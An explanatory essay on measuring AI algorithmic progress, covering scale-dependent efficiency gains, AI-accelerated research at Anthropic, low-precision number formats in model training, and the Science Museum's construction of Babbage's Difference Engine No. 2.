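*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by sorting published methods into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help at both small and large scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even hurt performance, until the model is large. Josephson and his colleagues tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, compared with the 10 to 50 times or more that the literature reports at large scale for the transformer, which is compute-dependent.

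Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. This estimate depends heavily on a single case, since nearly all the examples his team found were the transformer or its descendants. The team also tested at only one size and took much of its classification of advances from the literature. Distinguishing compute-dependent advances from others is useful, but 99 per cent is too precise for this evidence.

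More recent work suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale dependence. They treated mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is also scale-dependent, because a weak model may produce no successful attempts for training to reinforce, though no one has measured this as cleanly as for pretraining.

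One reply is that recent methods favour large scale because researchers were looking for methods that work at large scale. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so companies wanted methods that would help in the next, larger run and had little reason to pursue anything that helped only at a fixed size. If compute had stayed flat, the same researchers might have found other improvements. The historical record can't rule this out, because compute never stayed flat for long.

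People who aim at a small, fixed target still find large savings. Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold drop into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the program to its chips and 8 from better text. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's small-scale experiment. A lot of this progress comes from data, and it may also have benefited from what companies learned while building much larger models.

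Forethought argues that if larger computers open up new sets of useful methods, those available at 10²⁷ FLOP may be richer or poorer than those found at 10²². Future progress could therefore be faster or slower than past progress suggests. Using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

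That difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap can do as much after five years as a run 243 times larger could at the start. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, the factor is only about 25, and a cap would hold back capabilities much longer than its designers assumed. Forethought also argues that letting training runs grow while discouraging algorithmic research would hold back capabilities less effectively, because in very large runs even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

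### Measuring more often

Davidson agrees that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress, but he thinks that the effect is small in the figures AI companies probably use. He is interested in whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of this depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

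If r is high enough, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing. If that growth made new methods look better than they would have on a fixed stock of chips, the estimates are too high.

Davidson argues that the size of the error depends on how much compute grows between measurements. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5.

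When the figures are expressed as growth rates, which r uses, the first is about 30 per cent too high. This error matters, but it is far smaller than the distortion from comparing today's models with LSTMs. According to the fits above, tripling compute multiplies the transformer's gain over the LSTM by 1.5, while a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 15. Frequent measurement also updates the baseline. Once a company has adopted transformers, it compares newer methods with them, so the transformers' growing lead over LSTMs no longer counts as progress.

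The argument is sound for a company that measures this way, but Davidson is guessing that companies do. It doesn't fix the problem in long historical studies that count a growing lead over old methods as new progress. It also applies only to methods already found, and finding them takes computing power too.

### Computing power for experiments

Some good ideas show little benefit at small scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew. The Chinchilla correction was similarly hard to find, because exposing the mistake took many expensive training runs and correcting it saved little until runs were large. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could prevent researchers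 from discovering new methods as well as from using them.

Josephson reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments now use much more compute than they used to. Leading companies run them on dozens or hundreds of H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. If a hundred H100s each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a week, they perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than ten times what it took to train GPT-2. So extrapolation may work well, but only for people with a lot of hardware.

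A simple model treats software progress as the product of two inputs:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes this formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, doubling experiment compute alone by 1.37, and doubling both by 2.

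Tadepalli applied the model to METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But a company can keep training compute growing at its usual rate while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments.

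Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments, because those chips become more valuable if AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent for AI and 36 for the extra experiment compute, so AI's share falls below half.

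The two accounts imply different things about how much AI helps. If total progress doubled and 80 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from AI, then AI and whatever it brought with it raised progress by a factor of 1.74. Without extra experiment compute, AI would have had to make research labour about 2.7 times as productive to achieve this. If compute rose in step, making labour 1.74 times as productive would have been enough.

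Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the public evidence for it is only suggestive. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but that total covers more than experiments. Experiment compute would also have to be growing faster than it used to in order to explain an acceleration. Chips may also have been too scarce or too expensive for Anthropic to buy as many as would be optimal under the model, in which case AI deserves more of the credit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and a few years of these could settle the question.

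Even perfect figures would not settle how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, then without AI there would have been neither the added labour nor the added chips, so AI caused the whole 80 per cent. If Anthropic had been unable to get the chips, AI would have produced only part of the speed-up. Both statements can be true, because the first is about what would have happened without AI and the second is about what would have happened without the extra chips.

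Whether hardware and algorithmic gains can be separated matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. On Tadepalli's accounting, it is much less clear that the second condition is met, because checking it requires separating two causes that probably grew together.

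The formula may also overstate the effect of labour. It implies that a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress 12.6 times as fast with no new chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that experiment compute and AI capabilities may be strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A team that can test only ten ideas a week gains little from having forty, except a better choice of which ten to test. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

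If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, a slowdown in computing should slow both factors of effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025) models this using time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

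The usual accounting predicts a much milder slowdown. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, so that effective compute grows 14-fold. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, the usual accounting leaves efficiency growth unchanged. Effective compute still grows 7-fold, and progress slows by only 26 per cent. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency growth also falls, to about 1.9-fold, and progress slows by 50 per cent. A time horizon that used to double every six months would then take twelve months to double, compared with about eight under the usual accounting.

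Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, time horizon rose with training compute along almost the same line on logarithmic axes. This supports the model's link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic research would slow down if growth in compute did. AI doing more of the research could also make algorithmic progress less dependent on growth in compute, unless chips for experiments become the bottleneck.

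### Ideas that suit the available chips

Hardware also affects which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker writes in "The Hardware Lottery" that neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades, until researchers could run them on graphics chips. She recounts that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

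In earlier decades the lottery favoured symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical statements. Most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which handled such statements well but were awkward for the large tables of numbers in a neural network. Hooker suggests the capsule network, which is designed to represent how the parts of an object fit together, as a possible recent loser. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers. This limits researchers to fewer and smaller experiments, which makes them less likely to discover how good it could become.

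An algorithm can suit the hardware and also be better in other ways. The transformer suits graphics chips because it can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues also found the transformer 7.9 to 29 times more efficient than the LSTM when they counted operations rather than time. An LSTM that leaves most of a chip idle doesn't raise its FLOP count by doing so, so the transformer's fit with the hardware, often cited as the reason for its success, can't directly explain that lead.

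Hardware fit may indirectly explain some of the transformer's advantage over LSTMs. Because transformers ran well on the available chips, thousands of people spent years improving them, while LSTMs got no such attention. To test this properly, someone would have to put similar effort into a rival design and perhaps build a chip for it. A partial check is to measure methods both in FLOP and in hours on a given chip. If a method needs fewer hours but no less FLOP, its advantage comes from its fit with that chip. If it needs less of both, hardware fit explains at most part of its advantage, though the difference in tuning could still explain some of it.

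Gains from fitting software to chips are also easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the links between them become congested and the figure falls to 40 per cent, until engineers get it back to 60. If the company has doubled its chips, its useful computing has also doubled. An observer who counts that doubling as a hardware gain, and the recovery from 40 to 60 per cent as a separate gain of 1.5 times, would wrongly conclude that useful computing had tripled. The engineers' work was necessary to achieve the doubling but added nothing beyond it. The same mistake is easy to make when a new chip handles shorter number formats and researchers adapt their training methods to use them.

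### What can still be reported

A compute-equivalent gain is meaningful even when a share of progress isn't, provided it is stated with a scale and a baseline. For example, a transformer with the components of about 2023 needs about 26 times less compute to match the loss of a one-layer LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP on the same web text and with the same tokenizer. Someone else can repeat that measurement and explain any difference in the result. Stating which model's compute the scale refers to is just as important, because the same fits give a factor of 91 when the transformer uses 10¹⁸ FLOP.

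Cunningham and colleagues give a figure that meets most of these conditions. Relative to GPT-2 itself, the training needed to reach its pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. The figure can't be applied to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, where some of the same methods might save much more and others less. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller account would have to allow for scale.

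When measurements at two scales are available, both belong in the report, because the change between them shows how far the gain depends on compute. If a reader insists on dividing the gain, the method's share can be calculated in both orders, changing either the method or the scale first. For the move from a small LSTM to a larger transformer, this gives the method between 30 and 49 per cent. The report should also list experiment compute separately, because a method that cuts the compute for the final run by a factor of three may have taken a thousand trial runs to find. A laboratory with fewer chips might have been able to use that method just as well but not to find it.

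## How much numerical precision AI training needs

Number formats are one of the hardest cases for separating tool progress from algorithmic progress, because a chip's shorter formats are useful only with a training method that works at lower precision.

### How a chip stores a number

AI chips keep most numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent, and the rest give a fraction:

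value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2². Exponent bits set the range of sizes a format can hold, and fraction bits set its precision, meaning how close together neighbouring numbers are. In the labels below, E4M3 means four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest ordinary value | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
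|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.016 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Formats also have evenly spaced values between zero and the smallest ordinary value. In FP16, the smallest of these is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. FP4 has only one, 0.5, so its only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

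Shorter numbers speed up a chip in two ways. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of fraction bits, so a chip has room for many more short multipliers than long ones. Memory connections also carry more short numbers per second. *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in November 2026, gives peak speeds for Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, 5 × 10¹⁵ in an 8-bit format and 15 × 10¹⁵ in a 4-bit one.

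### How small numbers disappear

During training, the computer calculates a gradient for each weight (parameter), which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed. Many gradients are tiny. FP16 rounds a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero because the smallest positive number FP16 can represent is about six times larger. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network in which every first-layer gradient becomes zero, so that layer learns nothing.

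The second failure happens when the computer adds a small update to a large weight. Suppose a weight is 1 and the update is 0.0001. The next FP16 number above 1 is 1.00098, so the sum, 1.0001, rounds back to 1. Ten thousand such updates should move the weight to 2, but it stays at 1. BF16 is worse because its gap above 1 is eight times as wide. FP32 is precise enough to keep the updates.

Researchers have four main remedies, and most current recipes combine several of them.

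**Loss scaling** multiplies the loss by a constant, say 1,024, before the computer calculates gradients, so every gradient grows by the same factor. The gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold to within 0.3 per cent. The program then divides by 1,024 in FP32 to restore the original scale. Current software adjusts the constant during training, lowering it whenever a number overflows. BF16 makes loss scaling unnecessary because it has the same range as FP32.

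**Master weights** are an FP32 copy of the weights. The program adds updates to this copy and rounds it to FP16 for the heavy calculations. In one experiment in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), updating FP16 weights directly caused an 80 per cent relative loss of accuracy, while updating an FP32 copy matched the accuracy of training entirely in FP32. Total memory use was still roughly half that of FP32 training, because intermediate results, stored in FP16, took up most of the memory.

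**Stochastic rounding** rounds up or down at random, with the closer neighbour more likely. In the example above, 1.0001 lies about a tenth of the way to the next FP16 number, so it rounds up about a tenth of the time. After ten thousand updates the weight ends up near 2, typically within 0.03. Each rounding error may be larger than with ordinary rounding, but the errors are no longer all in the same direction.

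**Shared scaling factors** extend the range of a very short format by letting a block of numbers share one multiplier. Suppose a block holds the values 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 3 in FP4. Dividing them all by 0.5 turns the 3 into 6, the largest FP4 value, but the other three round to zero. If the 3 were in a different block, the remaining values could share a factor of about 0.018 and round to 1, 3 and 6. Smaller blocks therefore limit the damage from one unusually large number. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number.

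### Early experiments and analog chips

Some of these remedies are much older than the chips that now need them. Experiments on small networks in 1992 showed that learning could fail abruptly when weights or their updates had fewer than about 13 bits. Rescaling the numbers during training and rounding them up or down at random reduced the requirement to about 7 bits.

Many researchers at that time wanted to build neural networks out of analog circuits, which represent numbers as voltages or currents and use the circuit's physical behavior to add and multiply them. Noise limits the precision of these circuits. If a signal spans one volt and noise blurs it by about 4 millivolts, the circuit can distinguish about 250 levels, or roughly 8 bits. Averaging repeated readings increases precision, but each extra bit takes four times as many readings. A digital multiplier needs only about a quarter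 more circuitry to go from 8 bits to 9.

*The Effects of Precision Constraints in a Backpropagation Learning Network* (Hollis, 1990) simulated a chip with analog neurons and digital training calculations, and showed that it could learn despite the coarse analog signals. In 1992, engineers at Bell Labs ran a digit reader descended from LeCun's on ANNA, a partly analog chip with 6-bit weights and 3-bit signals. It misread about 5 per cent of digits, essentially the same as a 32-bit simulation. But they had trained the network on an ordinary computer, and training a network needs more precision than running one because rounding can erase the tiny updates made during training.

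Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) revisited the question for digital chips in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision*. They trained deep networks with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent and are evenly spaced. The networks lost little or no accuracy with stochastic rounding, but accuracy fell sharply with ordinary rounding. *A Simple and Efficient Stochastic Rounding Method* (2021) attributes this drop to ordinary rounding turning any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent numbers into zero.

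Recent analog work shows that the right method can partly compensate for imprecise hardware. In 2025, researchers at Peking University solved sets of equations to 24-bit precision using analog memory cells that each held only 3 bits. One circuit produced a rough answer, a second measured the remaining error more precisely, and repeating the two steps removed it. The largest problems had 16 equations. The same year, IBM researchers and their colleagues adapted small language models to analog noise, and the models did about as well as ordinary ones with 4-bit weights. Neither result involves training a large model, which would require the hardware to register small updates despite the noise.

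### DeepSeek's eight-bit recipe

FP8 was available in hardware before methods for training large models made use of it. Nvidia's Hopper chips have had FP8 circuits since 2022, and Nvidia's software supported training with them. Yet according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

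The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained a model largely with 8-bit numbers. Earlier recipes often used one scaling factor for a whole table of numbers, so a single outlier could make the rest less accurate. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128 by 128 block of weights. This made limited range less of a problem, so DeepSeek could use the E4M3 format for all its 8-bit calculations, while others had used the less precise E5M2 for gradients. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights in FP32.

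DeepSeek also had to work around the Hopper chip's imprecise addition in FP8 mode. To multiply two tables of numbers, a chip adds up long lists of products, and Hopper kept only about 14 bits of each running total. With 14 bits, a total between 4,096 and 8,192 moves in steps of 0.5, so the smallest products are lost. In a test with lists of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To limit this error, DeepSeek's program moved the partial total into FP32 after every 128 products, using a different part of the chip.

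In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss from FP8 training stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from BF16 training. In theory, FP8 doubles the speed of the main calculations. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would have had no reason to write its own low-level code if earlier FP8 recipes had been stable enough to save money. That is plausible for published work, but companies that keep their methods secret may have solved the problem earlier.

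### The best number of bits

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a general rule. They trained 465 small language models at various precisions and found that using fewer bits had much the same effect as removing parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/s))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits and s a fitted constant. The formula includes a cube because the weights, the intermediate results and the attention calculation each lose precision. Kumar and colleagues assumed that cost is proportional to the number of bits, and concluded that 7 or 8 bits give the best model for a given budget. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large.

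Setting s to 4 roughly reproduces these conclusions. The third column of the table uses their assumption about cost, and the last uses the GB300's peak speeds instead.

| Bits | Parameters that count | Effective parameters for the same cost (16-bit = 1) | Same, at GB300 speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.83 | No 3-bit mode |

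If the compute an operation takes is proportional to its number of bits, the best precision is 8 bits. The GB300 runs 4-bit operations six times as fast as 16-bit ones, and at those speeds the same formula gives 4 bits as the best precision. The best precision therefore depends partly on which circuits the chip maker chose to enlarge.

The precision needed also depends on the training method. *QuEST* (2025) used a better method of rounding during training and found that the best precision was about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found significant deviations from the 2024 formula and proposed a replacement that accounts separately for exponent bits, fraction bits and block size. Kumar and colleagues' figure of 7 or 8 bits applied to the methods they tested, in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and is not a fundamental limit. They called their trends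 suggestive.

They also studied models trained in 16 bits and then rounded to make them cheaper to run. They found that the longer a model of a given size has trained, the more this rounding harms it, perhaps because its weights hold more information. Past some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse.

### Four-bit training at scale

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4 bits. For most of the run, its loss was within 1 per cent of the loss of a version trained in FP8, an 8-bit format, but it was slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 62.62 per cent for the FP8 model, but its coding scores were about three points lower.

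The recipe used stochastic rounding for gradients and scaled the weights in square blocks, so that they rounded to the same values in the forward and backward passes. It also used random Hadamard transforms, which add and subtract the numbers in a group so that an outlier spreads across all of them. The transform cancels out when the chip multiplies two tables that have gone through it. About 15 per cent of the layers stayed in higher precision, because training diverged (the loss shot up and did not recover) when every layer used FP4. Removing any one of these techniques made the result worse.

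By June 2026 Nvidia had used much the same recipe on a far larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens using about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap of less than 0.4 per cent. It didn't train a complete BF16 version, which might have ended further ahead. Training diverged late in the run, and switching to BF16 at 16 trillion tokens did not prevent it, so low precision was probably not the cause, unless it had already damaged the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, for a related model, switching to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but not task scores.

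Two studies from October 2026 kept the number of bits the same and varied the recipe, which makes them close to swap tests. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten low-precision versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with a BF16 version after 160 billion tokens. The best version's final loss was 0.87 per cent higher than the BF16 version's, and the worst's was 6.53 per cent higher. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.15, these gaps are equivalent to losing a factor of 1.2 in training compute for the best version and a factor of 4 for the worst. A poor recipe could therefore cancel a fourfold increase in speed.

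In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2 per cent above BF16 for one model and less than 0.81 per cent above it for the other. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. But the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when they put every layer in FP4.

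They also found that weak recipes often looked better than strong ones early in training, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Training the model they used in that comparison, which has about 3 billion active parameters, on 150 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is more than it took to train GPT-2, so finding a recipe that makes a chip's short formats usable requires a lot of computing hardware.

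Training time falls much less than the peak speeds suggest. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling 2 Small with 4-bit numbers in only part of the calculation, and used 8 bits for gradients. Compared with 8-bit training throughout, this made pretraining 8 per cent faster and reinforcement learning 20 per cent faster in its largest jobs. If the 4-bit operations ran three times as fast, as the peak figures imply, an 8 per cent gain means that the operations they replaced took only about a ninth of the original running time. The rest was spent on calculations that stayed in longer formats, or on moving data between chips.

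### FP16 or BF16 in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own precision problem, because it usually uses two programs. One is built for speed and generates the model's answers. The other recalculates the probability of each answer and updates the weights. Both use the same weights but do the operations slightly differently, so their rounding errors differ. If their probabilities for each token differ by 0.1 per cent, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 5,000-token answer differ by a factor of nearly 150. The second program then updates the weights as if a slightly different model had produced the answers, and performance can collapse.

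*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traced the problem to BF16. BF16 had replaced FP16 because its wider range makes pretraining easier, but it has three fewer fraction bits, so its rounding errors are eight times as large. With FP16, training was more stable and improved faster across several algorithms and model families. The switch took only a few lines of code, and the chips already supported FP16.

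Later studies dispute that precision is the root cause. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), an FP16 run collapsed much like a BF16 run, and lowering the learning rate (the size of the updates) at the right time stabilised both. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) confirms that numerical disagreement alone can destabilise training, but finds that well-chosen corrections to the algorithm work nearly as well as eliminating the disagreement.

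The most informative experiment is in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026). Each program can run in a compiled mode, which merges operations and keeps some intermediate results in FP32, or in an eager mode, which rounds each result to BF16. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode, whichever it was, and collapsed in both mixed combinations. So the more precise mode was no safer by itself. Ke and colleagues then made the two programs round at the same points only in the step that encodes token order. This kept BF16 training stable in all four models they tried and added at most about 2 per cent to the training calculation. The fix removed only 3 to 22 per cent of the numerical disagreement in the three models where they measured it.

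Formats shorter than 16 bits can also work. In LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), five low-precision set-ups on a 30-billion-parameter model improved at nearly the same rate as BF16. FP16 is probably a good fix where it works, but these results suggest that the number of bits is less important in reinforcement learning than getting the two programs to agree where it matters.

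### Crediting the chip or the recipe

The chip supplies a number format, and the recipe makes it usable. Suppose that a 4-bit recipe makes training 1.5 times as fast on a chip with 4-bit circuits. The full swap test, ignoring everything else that is new about the chip, looks like this:

| | BF16 recipe | 4-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip without 4-bit circuits | 1 | About 1 at best |
| Chip with 4-bit circuits | 1 | 1.5 |

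The whole gain is interaction, so whichever of the two the company changes second gets all the credit.

Whether computing or algorithms appear to contribute more overall can depend on which is credited with the gain from a new number format. If, in one year, training compute grows fourfold, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold and the new format adds a further factor of 1.5, effective compute grows 18-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for 62 per cent of that growth if the 1.5 counts as hardware, and 48 per cent if it counts as an algorithmic gain. An analyst who takes the hardware figure from one source and the algorithmic figure from another may count the 1.5 twice and report 27-fold growth.

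A gain that needs both a new chip and a new training method can be listed as a separate, joint item, with a note on which arrived last. For FP8 in open models, the training method came about two years after the chip. The chip came last for stochastic rounding, which researchers were using in 1992 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips now do in hardware for 4-bit numbers.

Fixes for low precision also move from software into chips, where an analyst would count them as hardware features even if the calculation stays the same. DeepSeek applied its block scaling factors in software and asked chip makers to support them directly. Nvidia had already announced hardware support for block scaling in Blackwell. Earlier, the BF16 number format had made loss scaling, a software fix, unnecessary in much the same way.

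The next improvement may again require a new chip. Both of Blackwell's 4-bit formats use two exponent bits and one fraction bit. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) instead uses one exponent bit and two fraction bits, which makes the values evenly spaced. On a model with 124 billion parameters, this reduced the loss gap to BF16 from 1.73 to 1.39 per cent. Until a chip has circuits for this format, it can improve accuracy in experiments but can't deliver the full speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

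## Manufacturing precision, from Babbage's engine to AI chips

A new circuit is useful only if a factory can make it at a price somebody will pay. Engineers can test whether manufacturing held back an old machine by building the original design to the tolerances of its time, meaning the limits on size errors that workshops could then meet. If the machine works, lack of precision wasn't what stopped it.

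The best-known case is Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who spent fifty years designing mechanical computers and never finished one. In *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, Swade points out that no evidence from Babbage's own time supports the explanation histories of computing routinely gave, that Victorian workshops could not make the parts accurately enough. As a curator at London's Science Museum, he led the project that tested this explanation.

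### Building Difference Engine No. 2

Babbage designed his difference engines to print mathematical tables, using a method that replaces multiplication with addition. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37. These differences differ by 12 and 18, which in turn differ by 6, and this last difference is the same throughout the table. To get the next cube, the machine adds 6 to 18 (24), 24 to 37 (61) and 61 to 64 (125). It represents each digit with a toothed wheel and each number with a column of wheels.

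Carrying is the hardest part, because adding 1 to a row of nines changes every wheel. In earlier calculators each wheel pushed the next, which limited them to about a dozen digits. Babbage's machine adds all the digits first, and every wheel that passes nine sets a latch. Rotating arms then work up the column and carry wherever they meet a set latch, so they move at most one wheel at a time.

The British government paid for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 1, which needed about 25,000 parts. The engineer Joseph Clement had made some 12,000 of them when work stopped in 1833. Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, which handles 31-digit numbers with a third as many parts. The Science Museum in London chose to build the second design because its drawings survived intact.

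The drawings gave no tolerances, so Allan Bromley and Michael Wright measured parts that Clement had made for the first engine. Copies of the same part matched to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch (0.04 to 0.05 mm). Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, says that the museum used computer-controlled machine tools but made no part more precisely than Clement could have.

The builders also had to correct the design:

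- The number wheels turned the wrong way for the carry mechanism to work. Bromley solved this by replacing some parts with their mirror images.
- Nothing held the wheels in place once the operator had set the starting numbers, so the builders added locks.
- One large assembly appeared to do nothing, and they left it out.
- A steep cam (a shaped disc that pushes other parts as it turns) would have made the handle impossible to turn. Extra gears made it four times easier to turn and the machine four times slower.

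According to Swade, the builders of Babbage's engine used only solutions that Babbage had used elsewhere. One part contains a grade of spring steel that Babbage didn't have, but the steel affects only how fast the machine can run.

The engine kept jamming for months after assembly. On 29 November 1991 it completed its first full calculation, a table of the first hundred seventh powers, without a mistake. The museum added the printer in 2002, according to the Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2*.

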